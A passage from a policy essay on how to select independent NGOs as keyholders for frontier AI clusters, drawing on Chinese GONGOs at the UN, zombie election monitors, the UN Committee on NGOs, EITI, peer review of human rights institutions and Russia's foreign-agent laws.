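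Viana David's definition is broader still. He also looks at former officials, legal or administrative links to a state or party body, and party branches written into an organisation's statutes, and concludes that nearly all of the 106 appear to be GONGOs. If the true number were 100, the leadership test would have caught 46 per cent of them and the money test 10 per cent. The 59 are the groups that ICIJ's own criteria picked out, so the percentages in the table compare the criteria with one another and can't show how many GONGOs all three missed.

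Broad criteria can misclassify ordinary NGOs as GONGOs. Chinese law requires every NGO to register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and accept supervision by a government department or the Party. ICIJ rightly decided that this alone didn't make an organisation a GONGO, since every legal NGO in mainland China would then be one. Some of Viana David's indicators come close to this legal minimum. Public pledges of Party loyalty are also ambiguous evidence. ICIJ found them at 53 of the Chinese NGOs, but Chinese NGOs often seek good relations with officials because they need resources and legitimacy.

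Counts of GONGO submissions to the same review can differ widely. For a 2023 UN review of China's record on economic and social rights, Viana David attributes 44 of 89 submissions to GONGOs or groups that appear to be GONGOs. *UPR Stakeholders' Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), gives at least 23 from GONGOs or other bodies with ties to the state or Party. Neither organisation has reason to favour Beijing, so the gap probably comes from how much evidence each required before counting a submission.

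These figures don't measure how often a test wrongly rejects an independent NGO. Measuring that would require a group of organisations known to be independent, and nobody has shown that the 47 NGOs ICIJ left unclassified are. Suppose 100 NGOs apply for a seat and ten are GONGOs. A leadership rule that catches 78 per cent of GONGOs would reject about eight of them. If one in ten independent applicants also had a serving official in a senior post, as a museum trust or a hospital charity easily might, the rule would reject nine of those, and more than half of the rejected organisations would be independent. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but a gatekeeper would need to know the real rate before relying on the rule.

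The UN's human rights office also told ICIJ that it could not start separating "authentic" from "non-authentic" NGOs, because the distinction was unworkable and open to abuse. This is defensible for meetings that thousands of NGOs may attend, where admitting a GONGO wastes a speaking slot. But with one seat out of three at stake, declining to draw the distinction would amount to giving the seat to whichever state applied most skilfully.

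### Election observers who don't find fraud

Other states besides China do this, and in fields other than human rights. Viana David cites an Uzbek research institute's estimate that 66 per cent of the country's civil society organisations were GONGOs. The closest parallel to a keyholder is the foreign election observer. Governments invite observers to confirm that a vote was fair, and some prefer observers who will confirm it whatever happens. Political scientists call these groups low-quality or "zombie" monitors, meaning that they are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Outside long-established rich democracies, they attended about 23 per cent of national elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020.

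One Russian example is CIS-EMO, an election-monitoring NGO founded in Nizhny Novgorod in the early 2000s. It is formally independent, but its reports have been almost identical to those of the Commonwealth of Independent States, an organisation of former Soviet governments. The Commonwealth's own observers called Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election competitive and open, but observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe concluded that restrictive laws and the political climate had prevented genuine competition.

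Researchers who tracked 141 election observer organisations between 2000 and 2020 judged their quality by whether they had signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observers, a voluntary code, and whether they published proper reports. An organisation failed the report test if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. Fourteen of the 34 signatories failed this test, and eight of the 107 non-signatories passed it.

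Signing a code takes almost no effort, and 14 signatories did little else. A long report is much harder to fake, because somebody has to visit polling stations and write down what happened. The final reports of the high-quality observers averaged 43 pages. A gatekeeper could ask candidates for a keyholder seat to do something equally laborious, such as publishing an assessment of a past training run with the evidence for and against approving it.

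A serious organisation can also fail the reports test. The Economic Community of West African States says it writes detailed final reports, but its member governments usually don't allow it to release them. A keyholder that signs individual runs would be in a similar position, since much of its evidence would be confidential company information. It could still publish its decision and the type of reason behind it.

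Election observation also shows that an organisation's sponsor may be outside its home state. A country's close ties to Russia predicted whether it hosted low-quality observers more reliably than its level of democracy did. The estimated chance of hosting them was 42 per cent for a country with no exports to Russia and 60 per cent for one that sent Russia a quarter of its exports. This is a correlation, and trade may be a proxy for other kinds of influence. Still, a gatekeeper who checked only an NGO's ties to its own government would have learned little about several of these groups.

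Political parties can also sponsor such groups. In a practitioners' discussion hosted by the election-information network ACE (*"Zombie" election monitors*, 2017), Miguel de Brito described groups in Mozambique that registered as observers but never released statements or reports. Parties on both sides used them to double the number of their agents at polling stations. Checking only for ties to the ruling party would have missed the groups working for its opponents.

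### Judging organisations by what they do

Viana David treats an organisation as a GONGO if a state effectively controls it and it consistently promotes that state's positions and never criticises them. Founders, accounts and job titles are easy to arrange, so conduct is useful evidence, but it is sensible to require control as well because an NGO may sincerely agree with its government. ICIJ's rule was looser, and its figures imply that between three and 13 of the 59 NGOs it counted were included only because of what they said.

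Among the Chinese NGOs whose statements ICIJ reviewed, the most obvious warning sign, never contradicting the home state, can't separate government-controlled groups from independent ones. None of these NGOs criticised China in those statements, whether or not ICIJ classified them as GONGOs. Independent people had good reason to be silent. In 2013 the authorities detained the activist Cao Shunli, who had pressed Beijing to let citizens contribute to its UN report, as she tried to fly to Geneva for a training course. She died in custody the following March, reportedly after the authorities had denied her adequate medical care.

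It would be unfair to call an organisation a GONGO because its staff stay silent to avoid what happened to her. But the reason for their silence matters more than the label when choosing a keyholder, because an honest NGO that can't safely contradict its government can't safely refuse to sign either. A gatekeeper could rightly reject it on those grounds, and should say publicly that the rejection isn't an accusation, because a false accusation could damage the organisation's other work.

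States can manufacture criticism too. Chinese GONGOs already speak about the rights of children and disabled people, subjects the government finds less sensitive, and the government could easily let them add a complaint about wheelchair ramps in one city. Gatekeepers should therefore look for criticism that had bad consequences for the NGO, such as a lost grant or a long court case. This would still put some honest groups at a disadvantage, because an NGO in a small, well-governed country without frontier clusters may never have had a reason to quarrel with its government over anything important.

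A sudden rise in attendance when a state is under scrutiny is another sign. In March 2019, just after a review of China, 38 Chinese GONGOs registered to speak at the Human Rights Council, compared with almost none a year earlier. An organisation that leaves its own field to defend the state also deserves suspicion. At the 2024 session, a woman speaking for the Beijing Crafts Council and the China Ethnic Minority Association praised support for handicrafts and ended by attacking people who "smear our efforts". But China's critics also gather when China is under review, and an association for minority crafts has some reason to speak about minorities. A state could also avoid a sudden rise by sending its groups every year.

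Some GONGOs reveal themselves in their speeches. In 2022 the China Society for Human Rights Studies told the Council what China "will continue" to do in global human rights governance, as though it were the government. Two diplomats told Viana David that Chinese GONGOs were easy to recognise because they insisted that everything was perfect, while real civil society groups usually criticise. This test works for speeches, but a keyholder who signs a permit every week gives none. A state that wanted a veto over the world's AI clusters would also take more trouble to hide its control than it does for a two-minute statement in Geneva.

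Differences between what an NGO publishes at home and abroad are more revealing, since ICIJ's reporters sometimes found ties to the Party on a Chinese website that the English version left out. But an independent group may also use patriotic language at home to protect its staff and speak frankly in English, so a gatekeeper would have to check which version matches the group's actions. A GONGO that expected this check could quickly make the two versions agree.

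Harassing other NGOs is the hardest behaviour to explain innocently, but it is also hard to prove. In March 2024, four people who said they came from the Guangdong Human Rights Association arrived uninvited at ISHR's office, where activists were about to hold a secret meeting with the UN's human rights chief. ISHR later said that two of them had spoken for the China Society for Human Rights Studies, one of whom told ICIJ that she couldn't remember whether she had been at the office. The UN's human rights office said the information raised concerns but did not fully meet the standard for inclusion in its annual report on reprisals. A gatekeeper who required that much proof would rarely exclude anyone for harassment, but a lower standard would make it easy to remove a rival by accusing it.

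All these signs are most useful before anyone has a reason to hide them. A state could prepare a candidate by founding an NGO in another country and letting it criticise freely for ten years. The state would risk hiring people who really are independent, because it would need staff who could pass as independent.

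## Who applies the criteria

The same written criteria can admit a government-controlled NGO or exclude an honest critic, depending on who applies them. At the UN, the 19 states on the Committee on NGOs examine every application for consultative status. In May 2026 Türkiye asked the Association for Long-Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit whose work includes AI safety, how it stayed independent when one of its board members worked for the British government. China asked A Call for Peace Corporation how it stayed independent when all its income came from governments. Both questions appear in an automatic transcript from UN Transcripts (2026).

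A careful gatekeeper for a keyholder seat would also want to know these things. But under the Committee's procedure, asking a question was enough to delay the application, and a good answer didn't prevent another member from asking a different one.

### Four ways of choosing outsiders

At the UN, states apply the criteria. The operator of the internet's root key picks its own volunteers. In the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), under which countries publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay their governments, civil society groups appoint their own representatives. National human rights institutions, public bodies that states set up to monitor human rights, get their grades from a committee of similar institutions in other countries. None of these four systems chooses keyholders for AI clusters, so they are only analogies.

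| | States (UN) | Operator (IANA) | Self-selection (EITI) | Peer review (human rights institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 19 states, which ECOSOC elects | IANA itself | Civil society groups in each country | Four institutions, one from each world region |
| What they see | Application, accounts and answers to questions | Application and background check | What the groups know about one another | Founding law, reports, interview and NGO submissions |
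| How they decide | Usually by consensus, and one question defers an applicant | In private | By a procedure the groups agree among themselves | By comparing the institution with written principles |
| Appeal | ECOSOC can overturn the Committee | Difficult, because IANA keeps candidates confidential | Complaint to EITI's international board | The governing bureau of the institutions' global alliance |

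### How the UN Committee on NGOs works

An application goes through these steps:

1. ECOSOC, which has 54 member states, elects the Committee's 19 members for four years and divides the seats among regions.
2. UN staff in a unit called the NGO Branch screen the application.
3. The Committee meets in New York twice a year. The chair reads out the applicant's name and invites comments. If nobody speaks, the Committee recommends consultative status and moves on to the next name.
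4. If any member asks a question, the Committee defers the application. Staff send the question to the applicant, and the Committee returns to the case after it receives an answer, often at a later session. It closes the file if the applicant stops answering.
5. ECOSOC accepts or overturns the Committee's recommendations.

The most recent committee election was on 8 April 2026, for the 2027 to 2030 term. According to CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, only 20 states stood for the 19 seats, because four of the five regional groups put forward only as many candidates as they had seats. Only eastern Europe had a contest, which Belarus lost with 23 votes to Estonia's 44 and Ukraine's 38. Russia had lost a similar race in 2022. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, rates civic space as closed or repressed in 13 of the 19 winning countries. It campaigns for NGOs, so it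 isn't neutral, but the lack of competition doesn't depend on its ratings.

A state that worries about bad gatekeepers achieves little if it doesn't take an active part itself. Fox News' *Iran secures UN role with backing from UK, France, Canada, Australia* (2026) reports that the United States, which also won a seat, formally dissociated itself from the result and called several of the countries involved unfit. In the Committee's session that January, the United States had asked no questions and taken no active part.

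The staff screening gets less attention than the election, but it can stop an application before any state has to comment on it. In 2019 the World Uyghur Congress, which represents members of a persecuted minority in China, applied for status. Viana David reports that the NGO Branch replied in a private letter that the group promoted an independent state on Chinese territory, contrary to the UN Charter. The Committee never considered the application.

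### One question is enough

Viana David counted 747 questions from China in the nine sessions from 2020 to 2024, 18 per cent of all the questions members asked applicants. China averaged 149 questions a year, up from 85 in the four years before. Its questions accounted for 566 of the period's 2,977 deferrals, or 19 per cent, so other members caused most of them. In January 2026 China, India and Pakistan together asked almost half of the 647 questions, according to CIVICUS Lens. They asked more than half in the session that ended in June, according to ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026).

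Because any member can defer an applicant, the Committee is much stricter than its individual members. If each of the 19 states questioned only one applicant in 40, independently of the others, the chance that nobody questioned a given applicant would be 0.975¹⁹, or about 62 per cent. More than a third of applicants would be delayed, although each member had no questions about 97.5 per cent of them. Real members don't choose independently, since a few of them ask most of the questions. Even so, the share of new applicants that got through in January 2026 happened to be 62 per cent.

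Those who don't get through straight away do much worse.

| 2026 session | New applicants approved | Previously deferred applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 148 of 237 (62%) | 66 of 381 (17%) |
| May–June | 71 of 102 (70%) | 19 of 361 (5%) |

These counts come from ISHR, whose staff attended the sessions. ISHR helps NGOs apply and wants the Committee to reform, but the Committee's own report also gives 90 approvals out of 463 for the later session, according to UN Transcripts (2026).

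A deferred applicant with a 5 per cent chance of approval at every session would wait 20 sessions on average, or ten years. At the January rate it would wait about three years. Both figures are rough, because some applicants are missing a document and others face a government that wants to keep them out. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which works against caste discrimination, waited 15 years because of persistent questions from India.

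Many applicants drop out before the Committee decides. In the May–June session it closed 49 applications from organisations that had stopped replying. Two of these organisations had applied nearly a decade earlier and answered questions for more than eight years before giving up, and their applications were recorded as closed rather than rejected.

### What states ask, and the reasons they give

Most of the questions sound ordinary. Of China's questions from 2020 to 2024, 57 per cent were about the applicant's activities and 20 per cent about its money. The UN's rules require applicants to disclose their funding, and some questions about accounts are fair. In May 2026 India pointed out that Aman Welfare Society had 40 members who each paid 2,000 Pakistani rupees, which should have brought in 80,000, but its audited statement for 2022 showed 10,300. Anyone checking a candidate for a keyholder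 seat would want to catch a discrepancy like this.

The same fair question can be asked for another purpose. In May 2023 China noted that the Better Cotton Initiative, which promotes sustainable cotton farming, received a lot of government money, and asked for a breakdown by source, which is the information needed to measure dependence on funders. But the organisation had also suspended its work in Xinjiang in 2020 over concerns about forced labour, and by April 2025 it was still waiting. Nobody outside the Chinese delegation can prove whether the funding or the suspension prompted the question.

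Other questions have little to do with whether an applicant qualifies. China asked the World Bicycle Industry Association for its position on "the Taiwan issue", and deferred the Madrid Psychoanalysis Association's application over the wording of online articles that mentioned Taiwan. China says applicants should follow UN terminology, under which Taiwan is a province of China. A psychoanalysts' association can easily comply, but a keyholder that has already changed its website to please a government has shown that government that it responds to pressure.

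States also question the NGOs of their rivals. In a single meeting in May 2026, India questioned Pakistani groups, Pakistan questioned Indian ones, and the United Kingdom questioned at least seven organisations from mainland China and Hong Kong. One of these, the Beijing Association for Static Traffics, had written that it collaborated closely with the authorities, and the United Kingdom asked whether this left it with a role of its own. The question was reasonable, since many accredited Chinese NGOs turn out to be GONGOs. But any state with the power of one-member deferral can use it against a rival's NGOs, and the United States and China, as the most likely hosts of frontier clusters, would have strong reasons to use it on each other's candidates.

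An applicant's home state can hold up an application without a seat on the Committee. In January 2026 the Committee had just recommended status for the Transnational Anti-Organized Crime Intelligence Group, a Philippine organisation that had been waiting since January 2018. The Philippines, which isn't a member, then alleged that the group's certificate of incorporation had been revoked. According to ISHR's *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026), the Committee put a question to the group and deferred its application for the ninth year in a row. The allegation may be true, and the Committee could hardly ignore it, but the Philippine authorities also control the register of companies, so the government making the allegation could in effect decide whether the group stayed registered.

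Governments defend the questioning in general terms. China told the Committee in 2023 that it had always supported NGO participation "in compliance with relevant rules". In a working paper circulated in February 2024, 12 states argued that rich NGOs have access to the UN that poor ones lack and follow their donors' political interests, and that the local branches of international NGOs act as proxies for companies and foreign governments. The complaint about unequal access is fair, and donors do influence NGOs, but the Committee's own practice makes the inequality worse, since a large foundation can more easily afford ten years of replies and flights to New York than a village charity can. Applicants can speak to the Committee directly only by attending a question hour in person, and the Committee dropped that hour from its January session because the meeting ended early.

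### The vote above the Committee

A member that thinks a deferral is unfair can call for a vote to admit the applicant. In May 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom did this for seven NGOs that had waited at least six years. Members rejected the Center for Justice and Accountability by ten votes to five with three abstentions, and the American Center for International Labor Solidarity by ten to seven with one abstention. A majority of the Committee was therefore prepared to back delays that a single state can cause.

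ECOSOC can overrule the Committee and sometimes does. The Dalit network got its status in 2022 after campaigners took its case to ECOSOC. But ECOSOC's members are states too, and they normally accept the Committee's recommendations. In July 2026 they adopted those from the May–June session without a vote, and no delegation commented on them, according to UN Transcripts (2026).

One dispute shows how weak this appeal is. On 26 January 2026 Algeria raised allegations against two accredited NGOs. It said that Il Cenacolo, an Italian group, made politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council and didn't appear on Italy's register of NGOs. It accused CIRAC, a Geneva group, of selling passes to UN buildings, among other things. Four days later the Committee voted 11 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend that ECOSOC withdraw Il Cenacolo's status and suspend CIRAC's for a year. CIRAC's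 reply had arrived that morning in French, and members had not yet seen a translation.

When the cases reached ECOSOC on 10 June, Switzerland objected for itself and 35 other states, as UN Transcripts' *Economic and Social Council* (2026) records. It said that the two NGOs had received no clear written reasons and that the Committee had had only a few hours to consider their replies. The president then asked for objections to the decisions, nobody spoke, and ECOSOC adopted both without a vote.

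Algeria's representative responded to the criticism that consultative status "is not a blank check" but a privilege with obligations. He said that four days was the standard time to reply, that the members who later voted against had not asked for clarification in that time, and that observers such as Switzerland hadn't seen the evidence that members had. He added that voting ensures "no member holds veto power". Some of this is a good defence, and the charge of selling passes was serious if true. But the point about vetoes doesn't fit the treatment of applicants, because one member can hold up an application for years without a vote. Under the same resolution, the Committee took four days to recommend removing one group and kept another waiting for 15 years.

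The complaints come from more than one political camp. In June, a departing Israeli delegate complained of politicisation, particularly over the past year, and of apparent bias against Jewish and Israeli NGOs. In March, the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs and 125 other organisations wrote to the UN about repeated deferrals of NGOs that had submitted complete replies, according to its *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026).

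Maithili Pai, who works on UN access for ISHR, suggests limiting questions to the grounds in the resolution, letting applicants take part online and giving UN staff more of the assessment. For the longer term, she suggests an independent expert body or leaving the decision entirely to staff. Limiting the questions seems the most useful of these. Leaving the decision to staff would stop a single state from delaying applications, but staff wrote the letter that stopped the World Uyghur Congress, and they work for an organisation that states fund and direct.

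### When the operator chooses

IANA, which picks the volunteers who help guard the root key, has none of these problems. It can fill a vacancy quickly because it doesn't need rivals to agree. It also has an interest in choosing reliable, independent people, because obviously compliant witnesses would reassure nobody.

An AI company or a cluster operator would have a stronger reason to choose badly, because a keyholder can cost it money. It could do so without looking for a corrupt NGO, by preferring people who seem reasonable, understand the business and have worked with it before. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was a firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Losing candidates would have trouble contesting such a choice, since they would know little about how the company had compared them with the winner.

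A government agency that both licensed clusters and appointed the keyholder would be an operator in this sense too, at least for its own clusters. It might choose an NGO it had funded for years, in good faith, because it knew and trusted the staff.

### When NGOs choose among themselves

In each EITI country, a group of officials, company representatives and civil society representatives oversees the published figures. Under the EITI Standard, the scheme's rulebook, each side appoints its own representatives, free from coercion. Civil society members must be independent of government and companies in operations and policy.

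Having NGOs in the same country apply the criteria prevents a ministry from picking its own critics. These NGOs also usually know things that application forms don't show, such as who funds each group, which directors are related to ministers, and which group stopped speaking out after a police visit.

The list of voters is the weak point. Suppose 30 independent NGOs are entitled to choose one keyholder, each with one vote. A government that registers 31 friendly groups can decide the result without influencing any of the 30. Registering an association is cheap in most countries, and a state that controls the registry can make it cheap for its friends and slow for everyone else. The friendly groups can then hold an open ballot, elect a professor and publish the minutes, all without lying. Companies can do the same with associations of users or developers.

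Requiring a two-thirds majority makes a takeover harder, since the government would need 60 friendly groups to outvote the 30 independent ones. But it makes blocking easier, because with only 16 friendly groups the independent ones hold 30 of 46 votes, or 65 per cent, and can't elect anyone. Whether an empty seat is better than a captured one depends on what the scheme does with vacancies, and a state that wants clusters to run may be happy with either.

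A better defence is to fix the list of voters before anyone knows the vote matters. The rules could admit only NGOs that had published work in the field for, say, five years before the scheme began. That would keep out groups set up quickly to sway the vote, but not those prepared years in advance, and it would exclude honest new groups. The voters could also publish how they voted and why, although in a repressive country that would expose people who voted against the government's wishes.

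EITI relies on outside supervision as well. Its international board checks whether civil society in each country can take part freely, and can suspend a country where it can't. The board downgraded Azerbaijan in 2015 over restrictions on NGOs and suspended it in March 2017. Azerbaijan then left the scheme, and the board had no power to make it lift the restrictions. Suspending a keyholder would be a more serious threat to a country, provided that its clusters really did need the keyholder's signature.

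### When peers review one another

National human rights institutions get public money and are set up by law, so they would fail most tests for NGOs. They should be judged on whether they can criticise the state that pays them. The Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993, set out the conditions they must meet, including a broad mandate, secure funding and a fair process for appointing members. Institutions that comply fully receive A status, which lets them speak in their own right at the UN Human Rights Council, and those that comply partly receive B status.

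A committee of four institutions with A status, one from each world region, recommends the grades on behalf of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions. It reads each institution's founding law and reports, interviews its leaders and considers what NGOs in the country have written. The UN's human rights office supports the committee but doesn't decide the grades. The committee normally reviews each institution every five years, and can open a special review earlier if something goes wrong.

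Hungary's Commissioner for Fundamental Rights had A status from 2014. In 2021 the reviewers recommended a downgrade after finding that the Commissioner had not spoken out adequately on the rights of groups such as refugees, ethnic minorities and LGBT people, and had avoided cases with a political side. The rules give an institution time to show that it still deserves an A before it is downgraded. The Commissioner's further evidence didn't persuade the reviewers, and the institution dropped to B in 2022.

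This review found that the office had become less willing to say unwelcome things. A test of legal form or funding would have missed this, because the office still had its mandate and budget. The reviewers had all had to criticise a government at some point, so they knew roughly what such criticism looks like and when to expect it. They also gave their reasons in writing, which the UN Committee didn't do for CIRAC.

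The process was slow, though, and the institution kept all its privileges between the first recommendation and the loss of status. That does little harm when the privilege is speaking in Geneva, but a captured keyholder could have signed dozens of weekly permits in the same period. Peers may also go easy on one another, because a reviewer knows that other institutions will review it in a few years and that its own government might resent a harsh judgement on an ally. The penalty in this case was also mild. If a downgrade had closed the Commissioner's office, the reviewers might have needed much stronger evidence to agree to it.

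A scheme for AI clusters would also lack peer reviewers at first, because no NGO has held a key to one. It could borrow reviewers from neighbouring fields, such as election observers, auditors and human rights institutions. Once keyholders existed, letting them accredit one another would be risky, since two captured reviewers on a panel of three could accredit another captured NGO.

### Which mistakes each gatekeeper makes

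Operators choosing keyholders, and NGOs voting on them, are more likely to admit a captured body than to exclude every independent one. Operators want someone agreeable, and whoever can bring the most organisations wins the vote. Peer reviewers usually make the same mistake, mainly because they leave captured bodies in place while they gather evidence. They can also exclude a good organisation that is unlike their own, such as a new group with no published reports.

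A committee of states wrongly excludes NGOs that have annoyed one of its members, and wrongly admits GONGOs whenever no rival state questions them. Because a single question defers an applicant, the committee leans towards exclusion. Abolishing that rule would help both the Dalit network and the GONGOs. If the committee were filling a keyholder seat, a state might defer every serious candidate until the others accepted a weak one.

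Better procedure can fix some of this. A gatekeeper could have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to ask all its questions at once, each tied to a written criterion. It would then have to accept or reject the candidate by majority vote and publish its reasons. Rejected candidates, and NGOs that objected to the winner, could appeal to people the gatekeeper had not appointed. These rules would have helped nearly every NGO on the UN's waiting list, but not the seven that lost votes in 2023, because a hostile majority can reject a candidate within any deadline.

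Someone must also choose the appeal body, and the people who choose it could be biased as well. A scheme can limit the damage by using a different gatekeeper for each of the three seats. For example, states could fill one seat, a vote of established NGOs another and a peer committee the third. Someone who corrupted one of these procedures would get one key, rather than the three they would get by controlling a single committee that filled every seat. Under a 2-of-3 rule, one key isn't enough to start or stop a cluster. The three gatekeepers would still have to check that their choices didn't share a main funder.

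## Russia: how a foreign-agent label removes an organisation from public life

An NGO that meets every eligibility criterion can still lose its seat if its home state changes the law under which it works. Russia is the best-documented case. In 2012 it began requiring some NGOs to register as "foreign agents", and by 2022 the label barred its holders from every advisory or expert board attached to a public authority. The European Court of Human Rights can still rule on what Russia did before 16 September 2022, when the country left the European Convention on Human Rights. The court examined the law in *Case of Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), on complaints from 73 NGOs and their directors, and in *Case of Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), which combined 107 complaints.

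### How the definition widened

Law No. 121-FZ of 13 July 2012 applied to Russian non-commercial organisations that received money or property from a foreign source and engaged in "political activity". A foreign source could be a foreign state, organisation or citizen, or a Russian organisation that had itself received foreign money. The law defined political activity as taking part in political actions to influence state decisions, and exempted science, health care, environmental protection, charity and several other fields.

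The definition covered political activity "including" any that served the foreign funder's interests, so an organisation could meet it without working for that funder.

At first, organisations had to apply for the label themselves. Most refused, according to The Moscow Times (2025), and the Justice Ministry began assigning it. Later laws extended the label to more and more people.

| Date | Who could now get the label | What triggered it |
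|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | NGOs, which had to register themselves | Foreign money and political activity |
| June 2014 | NGOs, without their consent | The same, in the ministry's judgement |
| November 2017 | Foreign media organisations | Publishing for a general audience, with foreign money |
| December 2019 | Individuals, such as journalists and bloggers | Helping to make or spread listed outlets' material, with foreign money |
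| December 2020 | Unregistered groups, and anyone active in politics | Political activity or, for individuals, collecting military information, with foreign money |
| July 2022 | Any person or organisation | Foreign support or "foreign influence", plus a listed activity |

Law No. 255-FZ of 14 July 2022 replaced the earlier rules. Article 1 allows the label for anyone who has had foreign support or is "under foreign influence in other forms", if they also engage in a listed activity (*On Control over Activities of Persons Under Foreign Influence*, ICNL's unofficial English translation, 2022). The law took effect on 1 December 2022, according to Roskomnadzor, Russia's media regulator.

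Foreign money is therefore no longer necessary for the label. Influence can consist of persuasion, and support can consist of organisational, scientific or technical help. Foreign sources now include anyone under the influence of another foreign source, so labelling one Russian can lead to labelling another. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) concludes that the ministry can list almost anyone.

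A Russian keyholder in an international scheme would meet this definition by doing its job. Somebody abroad would probably train its staff and supply its signing device, which would count as support. The definition also requires a listed activity, and publicly explaining a refusal would qualify because the list includes publishing information for a general audience. The list also includes deliberately collecting information about Russia's military capabilities, which an NGO might do by asking what a large cluster was for.

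### How little evidence officials needed

Officials needed very little evidence even under the earlier wording. The League of Voters Foundation, an independent election monitor, received a donation of less than €3 and had no way to check whether it came from a foreigner. The authorities fined the foundation, listed it and had it liquidated. They listed another monitor, Artem Vazhenkov, for cashing in airline miles with someone who was not Russian. When a hotel in Oslo refunded an overpayment to the Civil Education Centre, Russian courts treated the refund as foreign financing.

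Refusing foreign money did not reliably protect an organisation from the label. Golos, an association that monitored elections, declined prize money from Norway. A Russian court first accepted that Golos had refused it, but ruled on appeal that by refusing the money Golos had shown "the authority of an owner" over it. Another review overturned that ruling after Russia's ombudsman intervened.

The Russian law sets no minimum amount or share of foreign funding. It therefore treats an NGO that receives a €3 gift from abroad the same as one whose whole budget comes from a foreign ministry, even though the gift would barely affect any measure of financial dependence.

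The exemptions gave little protection either. The authorities counted activities such as cleaning river banks, handing out free condoms and syringes, and holding a round table on nursery schools as political. Baikal Wave, an environmental group, lost its exemption once it gave an opinion on official decisions about the environment.

A label on one organisation could also lead to a label on another. International Memorial, which documented Soviet repression, paid the electricity and telephone bills of a sister group in Yekaterinburg. Since International Memorial was already on the register, the authorities counted the payments as foreign funding of the sister group. If two Russian keyholders shared an office or a legal fund, listing one would give the ministry grounds to list the other.

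The more recent case of Lutfiye Zudiyeva, a Crimean Tatar journalist and human rights defender, shows how hard it is to challenge a listing. The ministry listed her on 16 May 2025. Its evidence of foreign funding was household money from her husband, who had sold farm goods to three people with foreign citizenship. *Uganda to follow bad example with foreign agent law?* (2026), an account by her supporters on humanrightsdefenders.blog, reports that a Moscow court rejected her appeal on 11 August and a higher court rejected it on 19 March 2026, at a closed hearing that began before her lawyer arrived. If the scheme suspended keyholders while they appealed, one in her position would have missed 12 weekly signatures before the first ruling and 43 before the second.

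### What the label costs

A listed organisation must mark everything it publishes as the work of a foreign agent. The regulator's 2020 rules for media required a notice in letters twice the size of the main text, or lasting at least 15 seconds in a recording. Others who write about the organisation must mention its status. A court fined the coordinator of an environmental group 100,000 roubles, about €1,500, for publishing an obituary without the notice.

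Paperwork takes up much of the remaining time. Under the earlier law, NGOs on the register had to file up to four reports a year instead of one and pay 50,000 to 250,000 roubles for an annual audit. An organisation that operates without registering, or omits the foreign-agent notice, faces a fine of 300,000 to 500,000 roubles each time. Under the criminal code as it stood in 2024, someone who committed more than two offences in a year could go to prison for up to two years. The maximum was five years for failing to register while collecting military information that could threaten Russia's security. In October 2025 The Moscow Times reported that Russia had tightened criminal liability again.

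Officials can also put pressure on people around the organisation. Since October 2023 they have been able to make unscheduled inspections of anyone with a possible connection to a foreign agent, after a complaint from any member of the public, according to *Foreign agents*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). The Russian authorities have openly said they want to cut off listed people's income inside and outside the country, according to the Wilson Center's *Russian "Foreign Agents" Scenario*. A donor who had nothing against the NGO might still stop giving.

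### Exclusion from boards and public bodies

Exclusion from public bodies began with local decisions. In September 2015, officials in Perm kept a lawyer out of a meeting of the board that assesses judges because he worked with a listed human rights centre. He returned after finding another affiliation. That December, the governor of Kaliningrad barred members of listed organisations from his advisory council, and the council expelled the director of Woman's World, a women's group.

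In 2018 a national law took away listed NGOs' right to nominate members of prison monitoring boards, the only civil society bodies with access to places of detention. The 2022 law went much further, barring foreign agents from public office, the civil service, public commissions, and any advisory, consultative or expert board set up by public authorities. They may not teach in state schools and universities, teach minors anywhere, receive state grants or bid for public contracts. They are also barred from giving expert opinions on the environment and from investing in or operating critical information infrastructure.

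The ban on serving on public commissions and boards would apply directly to a keyholder seat that the Russian government had created. The ministry could remove the NGO by adding it to the register, without accusing it of misusing its key or showing that a foreign funder had influenced a signature. A seat created by treaty might escape this ban, but perhaps not the clause on critical infrastructure, because an NGO that can stop a country's largest AI clusters arguably helps to operate them.

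The Russian authorities could label an NGO a foreign agent partly because its director sat on a public body. Directors of several NGOs served on the President's Human Rights Council or regional bodies, some in a personal capacity, and the authorities treated this as political activity by their organisations. An NGO that accepted a keyholder seat from the Russian state could therefore have given the authorities part of their case for removing it.

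Russian officials have a point that a body with power over public decisions should not answer to a foreign government. If a foreign intelligence agency paid a Russian keyholder and told it when to sign, excluding it would be right. But a gatekeeper can't use the Russian register to identify such a body. The authorities produced no evidence in any of the cases joined in *Kobaliya* that a listed person or organisation was under foreign control. A gatekeeper should therefore ignore the register and ask for evidence of instructions from abroad.

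### "Undesirable" organisations

A 2015 Russian law lets the authorities declare a foreign or international organisation "undesirable", a separate status from "foreign agent". An undesirable organisation must suspend its work in Russia indefinitely, and nobody may distribute its reports there, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law. A foreign agent can in theory keep working if it carries the label and files the required reports. EUAA's *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents* names Amnesty International among the organisations that Russia has outlawed.

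Undesirable status is most dangerous for people in Russia, where the authorities prosecute individuals who were involved with an undesirable organisation. In *Andrey Rylkov Foundation and Others v. Russia* (June 2024), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that both the law and the prosecutions violated the European Convention on Human Rights (The Kyiv Independent, *European human rights court rules against Russian undesirable organizations law*). The court found that Russia had no explicit criteria for which conduct it would punish. Russian courts had also applied the law retrospectively, so to avoid prosecution people would have had to foresee which organisations the state would later ban.

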